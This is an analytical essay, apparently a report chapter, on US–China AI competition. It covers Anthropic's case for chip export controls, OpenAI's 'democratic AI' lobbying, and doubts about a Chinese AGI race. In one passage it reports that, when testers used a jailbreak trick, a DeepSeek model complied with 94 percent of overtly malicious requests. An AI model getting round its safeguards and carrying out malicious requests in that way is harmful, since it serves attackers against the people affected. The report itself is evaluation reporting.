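Anthropic expects the supply of advanced chips to decide which countries get powerful AI first. It therefore wants the United States to tighten its export controls (limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad) so that China cannot get enough chips to keep up. In May 2026 the company said it hopes to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months this way. Amodei's 2024 entente strategy already included blocking adversaries' access to chips.

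### Why DeepSeek did not change Amodei's mind

Amodei made his full argument for chip export controls in January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, and had reported training the model R1 was built on for about $6 million. Shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell about 17 percent. The controls looked pointless if a Chinese company could build such a capable model for so little money.

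Amodei replied that cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips. Larger training runs give steadily better models, and a better model is worth so much that companies spend whatever they save on a bigger run. For example, if a new method halves the cost of a given result, a company with $100 million still spends it all, on a model that would have cost $200 million before. Competitors soon find or copy the method, and the company with the most chips is ahead again.

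Amodei also thought DeepSeek's savings were ordinary. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's base model was also somewhat worse than the best American ones, and a model of its quality would need about half as much compute. Together, these factors would make it about eight times cheaper than American models from a year earlier. A $48 million model, for example, would fall to $6 million, though Amodei said only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". He did find it significant that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected savings.

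According to press reports, DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that several American companies would have the chips. He thought China's own chips would not be competitive any time soon, so well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of advanced chips, and he believed nothing else could.

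### Unipolar or bipolar

If China gets the chips, Amodei expects a bipolar world in which both China and the United States have powerful AI. He doubts the two would stay balanced, because even with equal AI, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses. Its large industrial base might also help it take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".

If China does not get the chips, the world will be unipolar, with only the United States and its allies having powerful AI, at least for a time. Amodei was unsure how long this would last, but because AI can help make smarter AI, he thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Three months earlier, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had expected this feedback effect to be modest and had relied on a bargain with rivals to make the lead last.

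In a footnote, Amodei wrote that the goal was to prevent authoritarian countries "from gaining military dominance", not to deny China the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. It is hard to make that distinction with chips, because the same ones can train a model that designs drugs and a model that plans attacks. Anthropic doesn't make it with its own products either, since it does not offer Claude in China at all. Amodei may have meant that Chinese people would benefit later, or through finished medicines, but he didn't specify.

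If, as he says of the bipolar world, China could dominate with equal AI, then the United States needs better AI just to avoid falling behind overall. Chinese leaders can reason the same way and conclude that any balance acceptable to Anthropic would leave China weaker. A writer at the technology news site 404 Media objected to having to choose between the two worlds. The writer would prefer an American AI dystopia to a Chinese one, but thought there were other choices. Tegmark had already proposed one, in which both countries wait to build AGI until they can control it.

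The unipolar world also depends on protecting American models from theft. If Chinese spies stole a finished model, China would not have to train its own. It would still need many chips to run millions of copies, so export controls would limit the damage.

### The lead Anthropic wants by 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) sets out a more detailed version. It describes two ways the contest might stand in 2028, when the company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived.

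In the scenario Anthropic wants, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip export controls. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies.

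In the other scenario, the US government leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. It also sells cheap data centers and "good enough" models to much of the world. Because China could win influence this way without having the best AI, Anthropic also wants the US government to promote American AI at home and abroad.

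Anthropic estimated in May that American models were "at least several months" ahead, so it was asking for a lead several times as long. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer with a 12-month lead has ten times as much effective compute as its rival, and a developer with a 24-month lead has a hundred times as much.

Anthropic wanted such a lead partly because of the danger of automated repression and partly for security. Its Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help, and if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had it first.

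Anthropic also argued that a close race is bad for safety, because companies feel pressure to release models without proper precautions and governments hesitate to regulate. It said Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

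The safety argument works only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. Anthropic does not promise in the paper to spend any of the 12 to 24 months on slower development, and a lead over China would not let it slow down without losing ground to OpenAI or Google. Its own safety policy requires it to delay a dangerous model only if it has a large lead over all competitors, including American ones.

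### What is an elevenfold gap worth in time?

Anthropic based its hopes for a lead on two estimates of compute. An analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans found that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimated that America would have access to about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its chip export controls.

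Anthropic did not explain how an elevenfold advantage would become a lead of 12 to 24 months, but a rough illustration, which is not Anthropic's, connects the two. Suppose the United States has 11 times as much effective compute as China today. China adds no chips, but efficiency gains that everyone shares quadruple what its existing chips can do each year, in line with Amodei's guess from 2025. China would have 4 times its current effective compute after one year and 16 times after two, so it would reach today's American level after about 1.7 years (ln 11 / ln 4).

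That is 21 months, near the top of Anthropic's range. The table gives the result under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Compute gap | Yearly growth in China's effective compute | China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 11-fold | 4-fold | 21 months |
| China misses out on gains from better chips | 11-fold | 3-fold | 26 months |
| China also adds chips quickly | 11-fold | 10-fold | 12 to 13 months |
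| Smuggled and rented chips narrow the gap | 5-fold | 4-fold | 14 months |
| China adds chips quickly and the gap is narrower | 5-fold | 10-fold | 8 months |

Amodei's fourfold guess seems to include better hardware, some of which the controls would keep from China. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone give about a threefold gain, and their tenfold figure also includes more and better hardware. If China's chip supply grew as fast as everyone else's, the gap would stay elevenfold but the lag would shrink to about a year.

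Distillation would shorten the lag further. If copying American models let a Chinese company reach the same quality with a third of the compute, the lag in the starting case would fall from 21 months to 11. China could also concentrate its chips in one project while American companies divide theirs among several projects and millions of customers.

By the measures available in late 2026, the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, were three to four months behind the best closed ones. By the same arithmetic, at tenfold growth a year, that lag corresponds to only about a twofold gap in effective compute. The real gap is probably larger, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, but it is hard to see how it could be near elevenfold.

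Anthropic says Chinese models are close behind American ones because Chinese developers are talented, get around the controls and distill American models. This is plausible, and the paper cites Chinese executives who call the shortage of chips one of their main constraints. But this explanation makes the case for controls hard to test, because Anthropic treats China's shortage of chips as proof that the controls work and the closeness of its models as proof that they need tightening. A better test would be to close the loopholes and see whether Chinese models fall further behind.

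In January 2025, Amodei thought that several companies could make good reasoning models only because the method was new and still cheap, and he predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as costs rose. That prediction has already failed, since several Chinese companies make good reasoning models nearly two years later.

### A contest with no finish line?

Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a "finish line" that one side could cross to win for good. It prefers to describe an ongoing contest for advantage and calls its goal a "safe, near-term lead".

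Other parts of the paper are hard to reconcile with this. Anthropic thinks people may look back on 2026 as "the breakaway opportunity for American AI", and it wants to "lock in" the lead. It argues that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that as AI takes over more of the research this leads to "a durable lead in AI itself". In the paper's good scenario, a lead also attracts allies, who then strengthen it.

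The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. A lead can compound and still be lost, for example if a later government sells China the chips or if American companies are slow to adopt AI. But if the loops worked as well as Anthropic hopes, China would at some point be unable to catch up whatever it did. Reaching such a decisive lead would be much like crossing a finish line. Anthropic's urgency depends on something like this, since it warns that the chance to secure the lead may not last long. In 2023 it made a similar prediction to investors about companies, saying that nobody would be able to catch the leaders after 2026.

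Anthropic's timeframe for the lead has also changed. In January 2025 Amodei focused on 2026 and 2027, while the May 2026 paper is about 2028. In September 2026 he wrote that his proposed measures would widen America's lead over the next three to five years, which he called the period "when AI becomes geopolitically most important".

### Lobbying in Washington

Amodei began making this case in public a few weeks before the DeepSeek essay, in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They wrote that Huawei's best AI chips were "substantially less capable" than Nvidia's and that China might not be able to make enough of them.

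In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or other restricted regions. It had already barred customers inside those regions. It reasoned that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to get American AI, and that Chinese law could still compel those companies to cooperate with the army and intelligence services.

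That December Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he said chips and chipmaking tools were the most important factor policymakers could control. He wanted the United States and its allies to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", both in AI and in the science and manufacturing that AI might transform. This aim is more open-ended than a lead of 12 to 24 months, because he named no point at which the lead would be large enough.

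Chhabra recommended strict limits on chip exports, tighter allied controls on chipmaking equipment, an end to remote access to chips, and common voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. He thought the equipment controls would give the most lasting leverage, because China can stockpile or smuggle finished chips but would find it extremely hard to build a full set of advanced chipmaking tools. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

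He also asked Congress to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to frontier models across the industry. He regretted that this would hurt well-meaning Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers, whom he described as victims of their own government's policies. This request seems to weaken Amodei's footnote about sharing the benefits of AI.

In September 2026 Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reported that ITI had urged lawmakers to drop three bills from the annual defense bill, saying they would hurt American dominance in global markets. Anthropic supported all three. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review licenses to sell advanced chips to adversaries. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to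 prevent smuggling. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

### What the US government has done

The United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls. Chhabra had urged the administration not to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best. Six weeks later, the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) ended the presumption that licenses to sell such chips to China would be refused. Officials now judge each application separately. An exporter must show, among other things, that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to American customers. China would still not have access to the more advanced chips.

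The Bureau of Industry and Security has been stricter about Chinese companies abroad. In May 2026 it clarified that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. This requirement dates from 2023, according to the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The requirement did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips.

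The Commerce Department addressed the renting of chips in a new rule on November 16, 2026. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule limits sales to overseas data centers and requires those centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licenses. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

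The rule took effect immediately, but it may have been delayed before then. Five days earlier, Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, cited sources who said that Trump had approved action three times but that his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had stalled. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, noted that the United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and that tougher bills were before the Senate.

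### Do controls push China to make its own chips?

One objection to export controls is that they will push China to learn to make its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing started its main programs to build a chip industry years before the controls, so it would be trying anyway. It cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. Huawei's output is also falling as a share of Nvidia's, which suggests that China is losing ground.

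The estimates behind this reply are shaky. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that the United States produced perhaps a hundred times as many, which implies a gap of around 400 to 1. The 4 percent figure for Huawei implies only 25 to 1. The figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different years and companies. Still, an argument that relies on a large and widening gap needs an explanation for why they differ so much.

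Timing matters more than either figure. China probably can't build an advanced chip industry in the next two years, so the controls do the United States little harm if the decisive period ends by then. But if that period extends to 2031, as Amodei's September essay implies, China has much longer to learn how to build one. Anthropic also expects AI to speed up semiconductor research, and China's AI is close enough to the frontier to help with that research.

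A related objection is that a shortage of chips forces Chinese developers to become more efficient. Anthropic accepts that they have innovated but argues that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute for experiments. If so, the shortage gives developers more reason to look for improvements but also slows their search. China has stayed close behind so far, though nobody can tell how much of this is due to better methods and how much to distillation.

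### Do the controls leak too much?

Amodei conceded in 2025 that China could smuggle tens of thousands of chips. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

Later cases have tested that estimate. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. US authorities are also scrutinizing Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips from those deals may have ended up in China. If a large share did, Amodei was too optimistic about what enforcement could catch.

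Renting chips abroad may weaken export controls more than smuggling does, because companies don't have to hide it. Anthropic's paper cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November.

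Anthropic treats leaks as a reason to strengthen the controls, which is reasonable if strengthening them works. Even leaky controls raise chip prices for Chinese companies and make supplies less reliable. But the 12 to 24 month lead depends on the controls working, and their record up to November 2026 gives little reason to assume they will.

### Does the policy serve Anthropic?

Anthropic has a conflict of interest in arguing for export controls. Chinese companies sell models that can do much of what Claude does at a fraction of the price, so anything that slows them helps Anthropic's business. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made this charge in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has its own reasons to oppose the controls.

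Americans have made a similar complaint. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, supporters of open models accused Anthropic of pushing the Trump administration toward policies that favor closed models (*Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models*, 2026). Amodei denied lobbying for a ban on open-weight models (Chen, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*, 2026).

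Anthropic can point to decisions that went against its commercial interests. It turned away Chinese-owned customers, and Chhabra said that to his knowledge no other frontier company had adopted comparable restrictions. It also broke with a trade association that includes Nvidia, whose chips it needs. OpenAI and Google would also benefit from weaker Chinese competition, yet they belong to the association, which opposed the bills. Commercial interest therefore can't fully explain Anthropic's position. But it does give the company a reason to be less critical of arguments for policies that would profit it, and outsiders should check its estimates with that in mind.

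### Does a large lead help or hurt cooperation?

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. It claims that the talks' prospects "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", because the advantage gives the United States influence over how China handles safety. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, the United States also has leverage over China on trade and AI governance.

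Xiang called this kind of position contradictory because Amodei admits that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation but proposes measures to hold China back. Anthropic could answer that countries often negotiate with rivals they are trying to outdo, and that a government with no hope of winning has more reason to accept limits. In a close race, both sides also fear that pausing would lose them first place.

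The failure of the Baruch plan in 1946 suggests that even a large lead may not secure an agreement. The United States had a nuclear monopoly, yet Stalin refused its terms and the Soviet Union built its own bomb. China might likewise refuse an agreement that left it permanently two years behind. A country with a large and growing lead also has less reason to accept limits on itself. Anthropic lists what the United States could gain from Beijing in such talks, but not what it should offer in return.

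## How did OpenAI come to speak of democratic against authoritarian AI?

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed that the world's main AI projects coordinate, and that an international agency inspect all of them. In July 2024 Altman called for a US-led coalition to keep "democratic AI" ahead of "authoritarian AI". OpenAI has since used competition with China to argue for export controls, but also for more data centers, looser copyright rules and relief from state laws.

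### An agency with power over everyone

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it was conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. To keep this safe, they suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that developers could agree to limit the yearly growth in frontier AI capability.

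Any effort above a certain level of capability or compute would also answer to an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers deploy their models. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would be free of such rules.

The three founders named no country as a rival, and their plan would have bound OpenAI along with everyone else. They wanted the public in every country to set the limits on AI "democratically", though they admitted they didn't yet know how to arrange this. They preferred managing superintelligence to trying to prevent it, because they thought stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work.

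### "There is no third option"

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in *The Washington Post* on July 25, 2024, Altman described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits and open up access to it. In the other, authoritarian governments would use AI to strengthen and extend their power. He wrote that "there is no third option", in a passage that Ma (2024) quotes in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*. He also mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world.

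According to Axios (2024), which interviewed Altman the day before, he said the American government and industry had to get four things right:

- Security, so that hackers could not steal trained models and the data behind them.
- Infrastructure, meaning many more data centers and power plants.
- "Commercial diplomacy", which included clear export controls, rules on foreign investment, and rules about which chips and data other countries could keep in their data centers.
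- Global governance, for which he offered two models. One was the IAEA again. The other was ICANN, the body that the US government set up in 1998 to standardize how people navigate the internet.

In this article, Altman wanted the lead mainly for the sake of security and values. He warned that authoritarian governments with the best AI would spy on their own citizens, build new cyberweapons and force companies to hand over user data. He did not propose using the lead to stop those governments from developing AI, although export controls would slow them down.

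The international agency from 2023 still appeared, but in a smaller role, as one of two models for the last of four tasks. The other model was ICANN, a very different body that coordinates internet names and addresses and does not inspect anyone. Altman's post from the year before had also described a third option, in which rival powers accept the same limits. He could reasonably have decided that this option was unrealistic, but that is a weaker claim than saying it did not exist.

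Some readers thought the article was a request for support. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", and that every emerging tech sector does the same. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell found it ironic that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI when OpenAI had, in her view, stolen it from the people who created it.

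### What makes AI democratic?

OpenAI gave its fullest definition of "democratic AI" in *AI in America* (2025), an "Economic Blueprint" published a week before Donald Trump returned to office. The blueprint listed three values: a free market with fair competition; freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, provided they follow common-sense safety standards; and preventing governments from using AI to amass power, control their citizens, or threaten other states.

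None of the three gives the public a say over what AI companies build. In 2023 OpenAI had used "democratically" to describe people everywhere setting limits on AI. In the Blueprint, "democratic" describes AI made by private companies in a free market, under governments that restrain themselves. Free markets and limited government are part of liberal democracy, but a company could meet this definition while ignoring public opinion altogether.

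OpenAI called AI "a race America can and must win" and emphasized money much more than Altman had in 2024. It estimated that global funds held $175 billion for AI projects, and warned that this money would flow to projects backed by China if the United States did not attract it. The warning leaves out projects in Europe or the Gulf, where investors could also put the money. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Fox News that America's lead "is not guaranteed" and that many of the Blueprint's policies were meant to maintain it.

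OpenAI compared AI to the car. The American car industry overtook Britain's after an 1865 British law limited cars to four miles per hour and required someone to walk ahead of each one with a red flag. OpenAI still wanted safety standards, developed by a coalition led by the United States. Within the United States, it proposed that companies that voluntarily let the federal government help test their models be exempt from state rules on the same risks.

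### Five requests and one rival

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. In its reply of March 13, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI took DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January, as evidence that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI made five requests and tied each to China.

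| What OpenAI asked for | What China had to do with it |
|---|---|
| Protection from state AI laws for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government | States can enforce their laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones, which would gain from the difference |
| Export controls that also promote American AI abroad | The controls would protect America's lead while other countries chose American systems over Chinese ones |
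| The right to train AI on copyrighted material | Chinese developers probably have the same data already and are unlikely to respect copyright |
| Faster building of infrastructure | The Chinese state can quickly direct money, energy and talent to AI |
| Faster use of AI by the US government | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its administration, security services and military |

Data centers and power plants directly help a country compete in AI. The argument is weaker for state laws and copyright, which Meyer (2025) singled out in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. Nearly any law burdens companies in some way, and Chinese companies can escape many American laws, so American AI companies could use the same argument to seek relief from most of the rules they dislike.

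In 2023, OpenAI wanted an authority that could inspect the most powerful systems whether or not their developers agreed. In its later submission, it wanted a "purely voluntary" arrangement with the federal government and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The submission didn't ask for binding oversight at another level to replace the state rules. This makes one defence OpenAI could offer less convincing, namely that it never wanted states to do this job because superintelligence needs international oversight.

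### Three tiers of countries

OpenAI's request on export controls shows most clearly what it thought a lead was for. It wanted the United States to be "winning diffusion", meaning that as much of the world as possible would build on American AI. Borrowing two terms from business plans, it defined the "total addressable market" as the entire world except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable addressable market" as the countries that would prefer to build on democratic AI.

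The plan would sort countries into three tiers. The first would include American allies and other countries that commit to using AI in ways that increase their citizens' freedom. Countries with a record of letting restricted chips reach China would be in the second tier and would face tighter security rules until they improved. China and a small group of aligned countries would be in the third tier, and the United States would bar them from democratic AI systems. OpenAI also wanted to coordinate "global bans" on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, including Huawei's chips.

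This would restrain a rival commercially, since China would lose customers, chips and access to American models. Anthropic wants chip controls to produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, while OpenAI put most of its emphasis on how many countries use American AI. OpenAI's estimate that the cost of using AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold every year helps explain why. At that rate, a rival can soon offer cheaply what the leader sells today, but customers who have built their businesses on the leader's system are harder to win over.

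The emphasis also suited the new administration. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials under President Biden came to fear that China would reach AGI first. Several of Trump's advisers, by contrast, doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". OpenAI opened its submission with a line from Trump's executive order about sustaining America's "global dominance", which is in tension with a promise to keep governments from using AI to coerce other states. Lobbyists usually adapt their case to whoever is in office, so the submission is poor evidence of OpenAI's own beliefs and priorities.

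*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that other companies shared OpenAI's concern with national security in their submissions. Anthropic warned of China's efforts to build powerful AI with military uses, and Google wrote of a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy.

### Taking democratic AI abroad

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a program that offers to help other governments build data centers and adopt its products on what it called "democratic AI rails". The program pursues a lead in markets and influence, since a country that accepts becomes a customer and has less reason to buy Chinese systems. The first partner OpenAI announced was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. This was consistent with the tests in the March submission, under which a country could qualify by how it promised to use AI and how well it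 guarded its chips, but it means that "democratic" here describes the supplier more than the government that receives the technology.

OpenAI offered Europe a similar partnership that June. In *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), it wrote that China was "making real progress in advancing its autocratic version of AI". It compared the partnership to the way Europe and the United States had built the world's financial system together, spreading democratic values in the process. In a plan for American infrastructure that September, OpenAI (2025) again contrasted democratic and authoritarian systems, writing that authoritarian governments "don't wait for their citizens to choose" and order factories to be built.

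### A pitch from 2017

OpenAI's leaders had talked about China in this way long before 2024. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

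China did publish a plan that year to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but this was much less than a crash program to build AGI. Eight years later, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that there were still no signs of major investment in such a project. Altman himself had used the phrase "Manhattan Project" in 2015 to describe what he wanted to build with Musk.

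The founders' fear of China was probably real, even if Altman claimed more to officials than he knew. Musk and Brockman shared their worries about China in private emails in July 2017, when neither was trying to sell the other anything.

Brockman has since spent money promoting this argument. In August 2025 he and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. It backs candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, cites a *WIRED* report that another group, also backed by tech figures, paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat.

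### Is China racing to build AGI?

The Transformer article draws on a study of the public record that traced how the tech industry has used the idea of a race with China. The article's author conducted the study with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. The article adds interviews with China specialists.

Companies have invoked competition with China for different purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition in the United States would let Chinese companies get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI used the threat of China to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. A website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for claimed that California's safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 submission. Samm Sacks of the think tank New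 America called this method an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

The article also disputes the premise. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and aims to get industries to use AI. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool its compute, which a state project to build AGI would need. Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Zhipu, one of the leading developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

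Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon and doubt current methods will produce it. They see the real race to AGI as one between American companies, which use the fear of a Chinese AGI to justify it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people connected to the United States have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

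This evidence is good on what companies said and what they stood to gain. It is weaker on whether the argument influenced what the Pentagon bought, because the Pentagon might have bought from Palantir and Scale AI anyway. The evidence about China comes mostly from public plans, and a government that wanted AGI for military advantage might not publish that goal. The lack of centralized compute is better evidence that China has no large AGI project, since the computing such a project needs would be harder to hide.

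Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded RAND and CSET. The article says both shaped the Biden administration's efforts to contain China, so on this point it criticizes organizations that its own funder has supported.

### The case that the competition is real

China is a serious competitor in AI whether or not it is trying to build AGI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls China America's principal competitor and cites its industrial policy, leading companies, large scientific workforce and vast domestic market. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. By late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones.

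Low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition either. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. It adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called the chip shortage a major constraint. If they are right, Chinese companies may be racing as fast as their chips allow. The researchers' evidence does not rule this out, because a country that could not get the chips for AGI would look much the same from outside as one that preferred to spread AI through its factories.

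Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both constraints on the industry and government policy, and finds Chinese developers "racing along other axes of progress". In Transformer, Kyle Chan of Brookings listed these axes as efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical machines.

Much of OpenAI's case in 2025 was about adoption. If China wants the world to use its AI, OpenAI was right that there is a contest over whose systems other countries build on, even if it was wrong about a race to AGI. The research is stronger evidence against Altman's 2017 claim, and against any argument that the United States must reach AGI first because China is about to. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin similarly accepts that the competition is real but questions whether it is a race to AGI that would give the winner a permanent advantage.

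OpenAI's leaders can also be both sincere and self-interested. Transformer acknowledges that some who warn about China are true believers with legitimate concerns. But a company that fears a Chinese lead, and profits when the government acts on that fear, has little reason to check whether it is exaggerating the threat.

### What the argument does to the other side

American companies and officials may push China into a race by repeatedly saying that it is already in one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to compete for superintelligence even if it isn't doing so now. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at the conference said this made things very hard for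 people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

One press report cited in that paper, headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence", suggests that this may already be happening. The two governments have also begun talking to each other about AI. Liu and Widder (2026) wrote in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Trump and Xi Jinping, who had met in Washington in September, were expected to continue their dialogue on AI in Shenzhen in November.

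Altman's statements in 2026 are hard to fit into a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. In April he wanted AGI shared so broadly that nobody would hold its "ring of power", whereas a year earlier OpenAI had wanted to bar China, with more than a billion people, from democratic AI systems. In November 2026 he and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. This proposal is closer to what they wrote with Sutskever in 2023 than to anything in the submissions about China.

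## What do Google DeepMind's leaders say should happen just before AGI?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026, has long wanted AI developers to slow down as they get close to AGI, so that the world's best scientists can work out the last steps together. For this to happen, either a careful developer has to be far enough ahead to wait without being overtaken, or all the developers near AGI have to agree to stop racing. Hassabis seems to have counted on a single leader at first, but since ChatGPT came out he has argued for an agreement.

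### From "Avengers assembled" to a CERN for AI

On DeepMind's podcast on March 15, 2022, the presenter, Hannah Fry, asked Hassabis whether DeepMind had a responsibility to pause at some point, and he answered, "Potentially." He expected a gray zone before AGI, and thought it might be best then to "pause the pushing of the performance of these systems". Scientists could then study the systems in minute detail and "maybe even prove things mathematically" about their limits. He had already raised this with the mathematician Terence Tao, and he called the gathering of great minds "Avengers assembled", after the superhero films.

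He also suggested some signs that the gray zone had begun, such as an AI having a truly original idea, producing a new scientific theory that holds up, or choosing its own problem to solve. At the time he thought AGI could be one or two decades away. He didn't say whether he meant a pause at DeepMind or everywhere.

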